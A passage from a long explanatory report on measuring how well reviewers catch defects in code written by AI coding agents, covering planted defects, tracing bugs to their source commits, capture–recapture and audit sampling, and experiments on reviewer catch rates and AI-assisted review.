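A trial in which most changes are defective measures reviewers when they are unusually suspicious. In Wynter's set, 25 of the 30 pull requests had defects. That was acceptable for AI agents that started afresh on every run and could not learn how common defects were, but a person working through the same set would soon expect a defect in every one. The invented team's 20 planted defects among 375 ordinary changes raise the defective share from 8% to about 13%, which is much closer to normal working conditions.

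Airports use the effect to their advantage, with a system much like Weinberg's radar room. Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, bombs and knives into the X-ray images of real luggage as screeners inspect it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often, gives screeners frequent feedback, and measures their performance. When a screener spots a projected threat, the system tells them it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

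Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such inserted targets improve detection of the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Each student did one block of 250 ordinary trials and another block that added 50 extra trials with feedback. For about half the students, the extra trials were scattered through the block and all contained a T. For the others, the extra trials came in a single batch and half contained a T. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. The students also took longer to decide that no T was present, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

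The benefit was narrow, however. When people looked for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra trials contained that letter. A team that plants only missing permission checks may thus get reviewers who are better at spotting those but no better at spotting anything else. The planted defects should match roughly the mix of real defects the team finds.

Other studies give less encouraging results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases gave no higher sensitivity than having two people screen each image. People in these experiments also looked at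 pictures, usually for a few seconds, while a code reviewer may read a pull request for half an hour and discuss it with the author. We don't yet know whether planted defects make code reviewers more careful.

A catch rate measured during planting may therefore hold only while the planting continues. If the invented team runs a trial in March, finds a catch rate of 70% and stops planting, its reviewers may catch less in June. Planting defects at a low, steady rate all year would avoid this and show whether the catch rate is drifting. This takes more work, since somebody has to keep making realistic defects and reviewers have to spend time on changes that the team will throw away.

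### Consent

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel under false names to find out whether review would catch the flaws. They said they told the maintainers about each flaw before anyone could merge the patch. The university's ethics board decided the study was not human-subjects research. In April 2021, more faulty patches arrived from the same research group, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, took them for another test. He stopped accepting contributions from the university, and kernel developers re-reviewed hundreds of its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

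The ethics board's decision is hard to defend, because the experiment measured what particular people did when someone deceived them. Neither the maintainers nor anyone with authority to speak for the project had agreed to take part, and the maintainers could not refuse because they did not know about the experiment. Keeping the flaws out of the kernel protected its users, but the maintainers still lost time on patches they reasonably believed were sincere.

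A company can avoid most of this by telling its reviewers beforehand that some changes will contain planted defects, who keeps the list, and what will happen to the results. The warning need not spoil the measurement as long as reviewers don't know which changes are tests. Airport screeners know about threat image projection, and Weinberg thought programmers would work harder if they knew someone had put errors in their programs. Warned reviewers may well be more careful than usual, which is another reason to keep planting defects at a steady low rate until the warning becomes routine.

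The reviewers should also know whether their manager will see their individual scores. A handful of planted defects per person is too few to rank anyone fairly, and people who fear for their jobs have a strong incentive to send back every change, which would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. A team can report group results and give each reviewer their own score privately. Volunteers outside the company who review its code need to agree separately, and if they refuse, the team should keep planted defects out of the changes they review.

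## Measuring escapes with real defects

Reviewers may catch planted defects at a different rate from the mistakes a coding agent makes in ordinary work, so a team has to count the real defects they miss. It can trace later fixes back to the changes that introduced the defects, have two reviewers check the same changes separately and compare their findings, or inspect a random sample of approved changes again. Tracing fixes takes the least work because the records already exist, but many escaped defects never appear in them.

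### Tracing a fix to its cause

When a developer reverts a change in Git, the version-control system most teams use, the default message includes that change's identifier. Reverts are therefore easy to count, although teams also revert sound changes, for instance when a launch is delayed. More often, a developer repairs a defect by writing a fix instead of reverting, and the team has to work out which earlier change introduced the defect.

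In 2005, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published a way to automate this, which researchers call SZZ after their initials. It works on commits, the saved sets of edits that make up a pull request:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, usually from its message or its link to a bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. For each of those lines, look up the commit that last touched it. Git has a command for this, called "blame".
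4. Discard any commit that someone made after the bug report, since it can't have caused the bug.

The remaining commits are suspected of introducing the bug, and the team can look up which pull request each one came from. For example, a fix might change `<` to `<=` in a line comparing two appointment times. If a coding agent wrote that line in March and nobody has changed it since, SZZ finds the right pull request. But if a colleague re-indented the file in May, the simplest version of SZZ attributes the bug to the colleague's commit. Later versions ignore changes to formatting and comments.

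Other errors are harder to remove, because the last commit to change a line is not always the one that broke the program. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes a developer who simplified a chain of conditions and left out the final "else". The later fix added the missing branch and also deleted two unrelated lines. SZZ can trace only deleted or changed lines, so it followed those two to the wrong commit. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Linux kernel commit that changed a constant used by several files but failed to update one of them. The fix was in that file, which the faulty commit had not changed. Over 13% of the faulty commits in the paper's data had no file in common with the fix.

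SZZ has no lines to trace when a fix only adds code, as more than one in six of the kernel fixes did. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 279 small artificial histories with known answers. In fourteen of these histories, the bug was an omission that the fix repaired only by adding code, and no configuration identified a suspect commit for any of them. This matters for AI-drafted changes because a missing permission check, GitHub's example of a fault that passes its tests, is also repaired by adding code.

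To measure how accurate SZZ is on real projects, Rosa and colleagues searched nearly 20 million GitHub commits for fixes whose message named the commit at fault. They tested versions of SZZ on 1,115 of these fixes. The basic version found 69% of the faulty commits, but only 39% of the commits it flagged were at fault. The most precise version, which flags only the latest candidate, found 57% of the faulty commits, and 66% of those it flagged were at fault. Lyu and colleagues tested six versions on a larger set of 76,046 pairs of fixes and causes from the kernel, and all six scored between 40% and 60% on both measures.

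AI models can use evidence that line history leaves out. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes an agent that reads the fix and chooses among the commits SZZ flags. If it rejects them all, it runs a binary search through the history of the affected files, judging at each step whether the bug was already present. *AgentSZZ* (2026), which lets an agent explore the whole repository, improved a combined score of precision and recall by up to 27.2% over earlier methods based on language models. Its largest gains were on bugs whose cause was in another file, where the earlier methods found very little.

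A simpler remedy is to ask whoever fixes a bug to name the commit that caused it, since that person usually knows more about where the bug came from than anyone will six months later. Linux developers have done this since October 2013 by adding a line to their fixes that begins "Fixes:", which other developers check during review. A team can require the same of its own fixes.

### Recent merges look too good

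Even perfect tracing would find only the defects that someone has noticed. Suppose the invented team merges 1,000 changes in January and 1,000 in June, and that 24 defects escape from each group. By 1 July, users and developers have found 15 of the January defects but only four of the June ones. The team would record escape rates of 1.5% for January and 0.4% for June. If it adopted a new coding agent in the spring, the agent would appear to have cut escapes by nearly three-quarters, although the true rate was 2.4% in both months.

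The team should therefore compare changes over the same length of time after merging. It might count only fixes that arrive within 90 days of the merge, and leave out changes merged less than 90 days ago. Another option is a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical research that includes each change for as long as the team has observed it. Neither method measures defects that take longer than the observed period to surface. For example, a fault in the code for year-end accounts may go unnoticed for eleven months because nothing runs that code until then.

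### What followed the agent merges of 2025

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) measured, without SZZ, how often merged agent pull requests needed a fix. They followed 6,774 pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 891 popular open-source repositories and compared them with 5,044 merged human pull requests from the same repositories. The data run from late December 2024 to the end of July 2025.

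A later pull request counted as a candidate fix if it merged in the same repository within 30 days, carried the dataset's label for a fix, and changed at least one file that the earlier pull request had also changed, not counting boilerplate such as changelogs.

Two pull requests can touch the same file for unrelated reasons, so the researchers checked whether each candidate repaired something that the earlier change had broken or left wrong. Two of them independently labelled 50 pairs and agreed on 45. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. The researchers used the 45 agreed pairs to develop instructions for an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which then labelled the other 4,716 pairs.

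One researcher later relabelled 100 new pairs, half from agent merges and half from human merges. The judge had labelled 60 of them as direct fixes, and the researcher agreed on 54 (90%). Agreement was 27 out of 30 in each half, which is some evidence that the judge was not simply biased against agent merges.

Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. A team that counts every later "fix" to the same file as evidence of an escape would therefore overstate the number of repairs about fivefold.

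The comparison with human work uses only merges from the period that the two sets of data share:

| Merges in the shared period | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| With a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| With a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Verified, adjusted for the judge's errors | 3.34% | 2.10% |

Agents might work more in repositories where all changes are more likely to need fixing. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues allowed for this by comparing agent and human merges within each of the 218 repositories that had both, then pooling the results. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39), which is compatible with anything from a slight increase to more than double the odds.

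Of the verified fixes for agent merges, the same agent opened 69.6% and people opened 27.4%. This suggests that part of the gap may also come from how people use agents. Sending an agent back to repair its work takes little effort, so some developers may merge a first attempt sooner and correct it afterwards, where a human author would have kept working before the merge. The fixes would still be real even if this explains part of the gap.

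Few warning signs were visible at merge time. Within a repository, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. A draft that took many commits may deserve closer review even when its final version seems fine.

All these rates are minimums, because the method misses fixes in other files, fixes that take more than 30 days, and fixes inside pull requests with a different label. The agents have also changed a great deal since July 2025. The study is good evidence about the tools of that period, but the 4.5% and the 1.62 may no longer hold for current models.

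### A matched comparison with the opposite result

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found no sign that agent merges were worse than human ones. They studied Python repositories with data up to November 2025 and divided each repository's period of agent activity into four equal parts. From each part they sampled equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests, for a total of 2,275 each. They identified fixes by words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix" in commit messages, then used PyDriller, a common SZZ tool, to trace each fix to the change that introduced the bug.

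In all four quarters, a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones contained a commit that SZZ identified as the source of a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, when it was very small.

The two studies disagree, although both drew on AIDev, a large collection of agent pull requests. Their different methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether each candidate really repaired the earlier change. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues relied on SZZ, and they point out that PyDriller's version had a precision of 39% and a recall of 67% in earlier tests. If about three in five of the changes SZZ flags are wrongly blamed for a defect, and these errors affect agents and people alike, a real difference between the two groups becomes hard to see. SZZ would also miss permission checks and other code that an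 agent had left out. But the samples also differ, since one study covered only Python and the other covered popular repositories in any language.

The study with checked fixes is the better evidence, so agent merges in 2025 probably needed repairs somewhat more often than human ones. The evidence isn't strong, because the study's interval starts at 1.10.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also report that agents' share of bug-inducing pull requests fell between the second and third quarters. They suggest that reviewers had learned the agents' weaknesses or that the agents had improved. But they describe no fixed follow-up period, and bugs in pull requests from the later quarters had less time to surface. Some of the decline could therefore be illusory, like the invented team's good results in June.

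### Why a fix rate is not a catch rate

Neither study measured how many defects reviewers caught. A fix rate counts only escapes, and only those that somebody finds, repairs and connects to the right change:

fix rate = defective share of merged changes × share of those defects that the records reveal

A fix rate of 4.5% means that 9% of merged changes were defective if the records show half of all escapes, or 5% if they show nine-tenths. Nobody knows the actual share for the repositories in these studies.

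Even a complete count of escapes would not give the catch rate, because the count also depends on how many defects were in the drafts. The table compares the invented team with a second invented team that has better drafts and weaker reviewers. For both teams, half the escapes appear in the records.

| Per 1,000 changes | Defective drafts | Caught | Escaped | Later fixed | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
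| Invented team: d = 8%, c = 70% | 80 | 56 | 24 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Other team: d = 4%, c = 40% | 40 | 16 | 24 | 12 | 1.2% |

The fix rate is identical, but the other team's reviewers miss 60% of the defects. The same problem affects the comparison between agents and people. Agent merges may have needed more fixes because the drafts were worse or because reviewers looked at them less closely.

The invented team's reviewers caught 56 defects. If the team counts only the 12 escapes that came to light, it calculates c as 56 / 68, or 82%, when the true catch rate is 70%. Catch rates based on records of later fixes are nearly always too high for this reason, so the team needs to estimate how many defects nobody has noticed yet.

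### Two reviewers and the overlap between them

Capture–recapture estimates the number of those unnoticed defects from the overlap between two independent searches. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* credits Eick and colleagues with proposing it for software inspections. Two reviewers examine the same changes without seeing each other's comments. In an invented example, Asha finds 12 defects and Ben finds 10, 6 of them the same. Ben has found half of the defects Asha found. If he also found half of all the defects, his 10 imply a total of 20.

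This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = n₁n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number both found. It is the same calculation as Mills's estimate from planted defects, with Asha's findings in place of the planted ones. Because the formula tends to go wrong when the numbers are small, statisticians often use Chapman's correction:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4

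Asha and Ben found 16 different defects between them. The simpler formula gives an estimated total of 20, so about four remain. Asha's estimated catch rate is therefore 12 / 20, or 60%, and Ben's is 50%. Unlike counting later fixes, this method gives an estimate without waiting.

The result depends heavily on which findings are counted as matches. If Asha writes that a booking can overlap after midnight and Ben writes that the end date is wrong, someone has to decide whether they mean the same fault. Five matches would give an estimated total of 24, and seven would give about 17. Someone also has to confirm that each finding is a real defect, because a false alarm from one reviewer raises n₁ or n₂ but not m, which inflates the total.

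Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose the changes also contain 10 defects in the handling of sales tax, which neither Asha nor Ben understands. Their findings stay the same and the formula still gives 20, but there are now 30 defects. Asha's true catch rate is 40% and Ben's is 33%, and 14 defects remain instead of four. The estimate also comes out too low if both reviewers mostly find the obvious defects, because their lists then overlap more than they would by chance.

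Studies of software inspections have repeatedly found this bias. Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method in *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and tried to correct them with a factor based on experience. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) recommend a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. This may improve the estimates, but it requires more reviewers than most pull requests get.

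The formula can also overestimate the number of defects. If Asha reads only the database code and Ben only the interface, they will share few findings and the estimate will be far too high. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, applied the method to requirements documents from a student project, and their estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after two.

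When two reviewers both read everything, a team should treat the estimate as a likely minimum. Two runs of the same AI reviewer are especially unsuitable because they probably miss most of the same defects. If each run found 12 defects and 11 were the same, the formula would put the total at 13, no matter how many defects the model couldn't recognise. A person and an AI reviewer might make a better pair, as long as the person doesn't see the AI's comments first.

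### Audit samples

An audit sample doesn't depend on whether two reviewers think alike. For each change in the sample, an inspector might write new tests from the specification, try unusual inputs and run the change with the rest of the system. At two hours each, 100 changes would take one person five working weeks.

Suppose the invented team approves 2,000 changes and audits 100 of them. If three are defective, the estimated defect rate is 3%, or 60 of the 2,000 changes. The 95% interval is about 1.0% to 8.5%, or 20 to 170 defective changes. This is a wide range for five weeks' work, but the estimate does not depend on users noticing the defects.

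Auditors miss defects too. If they find 80% of the defective changes in the sample, the best estimate rises from 3% to 3.75%. To estimate how much they miss, the team can have two people audit some of the same changes separately and record which defects each found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers methods for cases where nobody kept such a record, but notes that knowing which defects both inspectors found should make the estimates more precise. If both auditors tend to miss the same defects, the estimated defect rate will still be too low.

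#### Checking only suspicious changes

If the invented team spends those five weeks only on the changes most likely to be wrong, it can't reliably estimate how many of its 2,000 approved changes are defective. Suppose 200 look suspicious because they were unusually large or were approved unusually fast, and 24 of these are defective, along with 36 of the other 1,800. Inspecting only the 200 would find the 24. Applying their 12% defect rate to all 2,000 changes would give an estimate of 240 defective changes, while assuming the other 1,800 were sound would miss 36 of the actual 60.

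Medical researchers call this kind of error verification bias. It occurs when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test looked worrying, so people the first test wrongly cleared go uncounted. Code review has the same problem when a team rechecks only changes that already caused concern, because the team is then least likely to find the defects that reviewers confidently approved.

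The team can still check suspicious changes more often, provided that every change has some chance of selection and the team knows what that chance was. It might pick 100 of the 200 suspicious changes and 100 of the 1,800 others, then give each one a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection:

| Approved changes | Total | Audited | Weight | Defective in audit | Estimated defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
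| Suspicious | 200 | 100 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Others | 1,800 | 100 | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | | 14 | 60 |

Without the weights, the estimated defect rate among approved changes would be 7% (14 in 200), rather than 3% (60 in 2,000). However, the weighted estimate depends heavily on a few findings. Two defects found among the ordinary changes account for more than half of the 60, and one more would have raised the total to 78. Weighting also cannot correct for changes that had no chance of selection, such as those a team exempts from audits because a trusted engineer approved them.

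### Comparing planted and real defects

An audit also lets the team check the catch rate it measured with planted defects. To approve 2,000 changes, the invented team has to review about 2,350, and its reviewers catch about 131 real defects. The audit's estimate is 60 escapes, so the estimated catch rate for real defects is 131 / (131 + 60), or 69%, close to the 70% from the planted defects. However, the audit's interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 44% to 87%, so the audit could not have detected a moderate difference between the two methods.

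The audit would reveal a large difference between the catch rates for planted and real defects. If 10 of the 100 audited changes had been defective, the team would estimate 200 escapes and a catch rate of 40%, with an interval from about 27% to 54%, well below the 70% from planted defects. The most likely explanation would be that the planted defects were easier to find than the real ones, as they were in Mahmud's experiment with chip designs. The reviewers might also have been more careful during the trial, or the auditors might have used a broader definition of a defect than the people who scored the reviews. The team can rule out a difference in definitions by having the same person apply the same written rules to both the audit and the reviews.

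Planted defects can also expose errors in the audit. If the person who keeps the list slips a few defective changes into the auditors' sample, the team can measure what share of them the auditors find. The team must leave these changes out of its estimate of real escapes.

If the planted defects turn out to be too easy to catch, the team can model the next ones on the escapes the audit found.

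## How many defects human reviewers catch

In two online experiments, 3% to 65% of reviewers found a planted defect without being told what to look for, depending on the defect. The invented team's catch rate of 70% would be good by that standard. Reviewers in both experiments read unfamiliar, human-written code, so the figures are better for showing what affects a catch rate than for predicting any one team's.

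### Older figures from real projects

Some early claims were higher. In 1976 Michael Fagan introduced formal inspections, in which a trained moderator met with a small team to go through the code. He reported that inspections could find most errors before testing, and up to 80% in some cases, according to Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*. Most teams now have one or two people comment on a pull request without meeting, so Fagan's results are a poor guide to review today.

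In *Investigating code review quality* (2015), Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied the newer kind of review at Mozilla, using 27,270 commits that remained after filtering, from January 2013 to January 2014. They linked these commits to bug reports and used the SZZ algorithm to find the ones that had introduced a bug, according to Ge's *Summary of Investigating code review quality*. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that 54% to 56% of the reviews missed bugs.

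The Mozilla percentage is a share of all reviews, including reviews of sound changes, so it is closer to the defective share of approvals than to the miss rate. It doesn't show that reviewers caught the other 44% to 46% of defects. For the invented team, the defective share of approvals is 2.8% and the miss rate is 30%.

SZZ also flags many commits that did not introduce a bug. If the Mozilla researchers' version was about as accurate as the basic one that Rosa and colleagues tested, with 39% precision and 69% recall, the true share of commits that introduced a bug would be nearer 30%. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports a much lower figure for Firefox, 12.2% of 97,347 pull requests merged between May 2019 and January 2025. That figure is a minimum, because it counts only bugs that someone noticed and linked to the pull request that caused them. The different ways of counting could explain much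 of the gap between 54% and 12.2%, so the two figures don't show that Mozilla's reviewers became four times as good at catching bugs.

Bavota and Russo, whose study is summarised in the same literature review, found that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. If both groups started out equally defective, reviewers must have stopped more than half of the defects. But the groups probably did not start out equal, because developers choose which changes skip review and may choose trivial or rushed ones.

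### Planted vulnerabilities

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know where the defects are. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Every version contained an ordinary bug in a corner case. For 80 people, the code also put a user's text straight into a database query, which lets an attacker rewrite the query (an SQL injection). For the other 66, it also accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. The researchers did not tell anyone beforehand that the study was about security.

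A later study, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), used 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break, and logged the user's password whenever a database error occurred. Of the 150 participants, 33 received no special instructions.

| Planted defect | Reviewers | Found it |
|---|---|---|
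| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| Ordinary corner-case bug | 146 | 76 (52%) |
| Missing check on a number | 66 | 14 (21%) |
| Outdated password algorithm | 33 | 7 (21%) |
| Password written to a log | 33 | 1 (3%) |

The SQL injection and the missing check both occur because the code uses input without validating it. Programmers learn about SQL injection from textbooks, and many participants said they recognised it at once, but they aren't taught a standard attack that uses a negative number of holidays. The only uninstructed participant who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about card numbers in logs.

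A catch rate therefore depends heavily on which defects go into the trial. These reviewers would have caught 43% of a team's planted defects if half were SQL injections and half were missing checks, and 61% if nine in ten were SQL injections.

The researchers counted a defect as found when a reviewer's remarks identified it, which is slightly more generous than also requiring the reviewer to withhold approval. But participants had never seen the code before and faced no consequences for missing a defect, so they may have done worse than they would at work. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment finished it, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. Every participant reviewed defective code, so neither experiment shows how often they would have sent back a sound change.

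### Code with an AI label

Both experiments used human-written code. Among the studies described so far, the closest figure to a human catch rate for AI-generated code is the 49% that Kaufman and colleagues found for single-line assertions.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review code differently when they believe an AI model wrote it. The study recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files presented as pull requests. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so any difference in how the two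 groups read it could not come from the code.

Eye tracking showed that the label made more difference on complex code. Participants' eyes rested on one complex 25-line passage for about 15 seconds (60%) longer when it carried the label. The increase was about 5 seconds (33%) on a simpler six-line passage, and there was hardly any on very short code. People who read closely move their eyes in shorter jumps. The label made no meaningful difference to the length of these jumps, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

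Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files to make the task realistic, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not score whether anyone found the faults. The extra seconds may therefore have raised the catch rate, produced more false alarms, or done neither. In an earlier study that they cite, people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but this may be because people keep looking at a bug after they spot it.

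The interviews suggest that the effect could differ between reviewers. Twelve of the 32 participants said they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who distrusted AI checked the code's logic, while those with more trust in AI focused on style and consistency. One test manager, who expected more logical errors from people than from AI, reported paying little attention to the labelled code unless there was time to spare. Such a reviewer could easily miss the error when a coding agent's code is tidy but implements the wrong rule.

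Seven participants compared the code with the prompt to check whether the tool had followed it. This might reveal misread instructions, but not errors in the prompt itself. Participants wrote comments and chose whether to approve each file, so a follow-up could score those comments against the planted faults. The follow-up would still measure only the effect of the label, because a coding agent's own mistakes may be harder or easier to spot than faults planted in human code.

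### Starting from an AI's comments

Many reviewers now open a pull request and find an AI reviewer's comments already there. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how such comments affect human reviews. They had 29 developers write 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted quality issues. Developers started a third of the reviews from nothing, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers falsely presented as an AI's work.

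Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, whether they started from nothing or from GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had already named 42% of them on average, so the developers added few of their own. With the review, they reported more issues in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7 without it, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers gave GPT-4's extra findings an average severity of 1.6 out of 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. One of the serious issues GPT-4 missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

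This looks like automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system and stop checking for what it has missed. Across all the reviews, developers who started without a review commented on 484 different lines, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371, mostly lines already mentioned in that review. Kamalı and colleagues suggest that automated support can draw people's attention to easier problems. The AI's comments also didn't save time or make the developers more confident.

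The developers who received the complete list usually reported all the planted issues. So in both groups that received comments, developers mostly reported what was on their list. If this still holds, a person who reads an AI's comments first may catch little more than the AI does, even if they would catch many more defects alone. Current AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, so reading their comments first may do less harm now, but the person is still less likely to notice a defect that the AI missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

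The experiment is too small to show that GPT-4's help made no difference. The estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval ranges from about halving the odds to about doubling them. Only about 14 of the 48 issues were functional defects, and most of the others were problems such as duplicated code and misleading documentation. The 50% catch rate therefore mainly measures how often reviewers found problems that make code hard to maintain.

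### Twice as many pull requests

All these experiments gave reviewers only a few pieces of code to check. At work, the number of changes waiting for review also matters, and AI has raised it sharply in some companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

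The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

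The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Those reviewers may still have read the changes carefully, but people cannot catch defects in the 32% of pull requests that no person reviews. If the invented team's reviewers looked at only 68% of its changes and still caught 70% of the defects in those, they would catch 38 of the 80 defects (48%) instead of 56, not counting any that an AI reviewer found in the other changes.

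He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but the likelihood of opening a new feature there rose by almost as much. They seemed to be doing more work in general, not just more repairs.

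Quality may really have held. AI reviewers could have caught the defects that people no longer looked for, or the drafts could have improved, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during the study. But better drafts can also hide worse reviewing, because the escape rate depends on both. Better drafts might even have made the company's human reviewers worse, since people miss more of what they rarely see.

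The revert rate may also be too insensitive to show a moderate decline in the catch rate. Suppose the invented team reverts one in ten of its escapes, plus ten sound changes per 1,000 for other reasons. With 24 escapes per 1,000 changes, it makes 12.4 reverts. If its catch rate dropped to 55%, escapes would rise by half, to 36, but reverts would rise only to 13.6, an increase few managers would notice. The company's revert rate also divides reverts of older work by a fast-growing number of new pull requests, which pushes the rate down even if nothing has improved.

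Bug fixes give some reason for concern. After allowing for differences between developers, He and colleagues estimated that bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times by April 2026, while all pull requests had grown 1.8 times. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones, and AI tools may use the word "fix" more often in titles. The evidence makes a collapse in quality unlikely but is compatible with a sizeable rise in defects that escape review. An audit sample from before and after the change would have been much stronger evidence.

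Open-source code also gets little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests that combined human and AI work had no review or comment from anyone but the person who opened them. Across 332 active repositories, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds review rates 3 to 12 percentage points lower in the AI group. That gap is no longer consistent when the figures are weighted by contributor, but reviewers' comments per line of code have also declined.

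### What raises or lowers the catch rate

#### Guidance

Telling people what to look for had the largest measured effect. In the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues told 41 participants that the researchers were interested in security. Of these, 46% found the password in the log and 61% found the outdated algorithm, compared with 3% and 21% of those who were not told this. The eightfold increase in probability reported in the paper's summary is a ratio of odds. The share of participants who found the defect rose about fifteenfold for the password and threefold for the algorithm.

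Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection. Participants found the two defects 46% and 57% of the time with a 22-item security checklist, and 46% and 68% of the time with a seven-item version tailored to the code. Nearly all of the improvement came from a single sentence of instruction, although some of it may have been due to people objecting more readily to everything.

Guidance can also narrow what people look for. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. On this second look, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, 7 of the remaining 52 found the missing check, and nobody found the ordinary bug. Some participants who had already found that bug assumed it was the vulnerability and stopped searching.

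#### Time and interruptions

In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer reviewing were more likely to find the password in the log, and each step up the researchers' scale of interruptions cut the odds of finding it by about a third. Neither factor significantly affected whether reviewers found the outdated algorithm, perhaps because people who know that MD5 is broken recognise the name immediately. The researchers did not assign review times, so the slower reviewers may just have been more careful people. In the 2021 experiment, review duration made no significant difference.

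Long review queues may also affect how many defects reviewers catch. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, Kononenko and colleagues found that changes reviewed when the queue was longer were more likely to contain bugs.

#### Size

Tufano and colleagues used programs of 75 to 528 lines, though they did not design their study to test the effect of size. Developers' odds of finding an issue in a set of text utilities, more than 400 lines long in either language, were about an eighth of their odds in a much shorter maze generator. The analysis controlled for the type of issue, but the two programs contained different issues, so length may not fully explain the gap. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines while reviewers' workload doubled. If issues are harder to find in longer changes, this growth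 would have made the reviewers' already difficult job harder.

#### Familiarity

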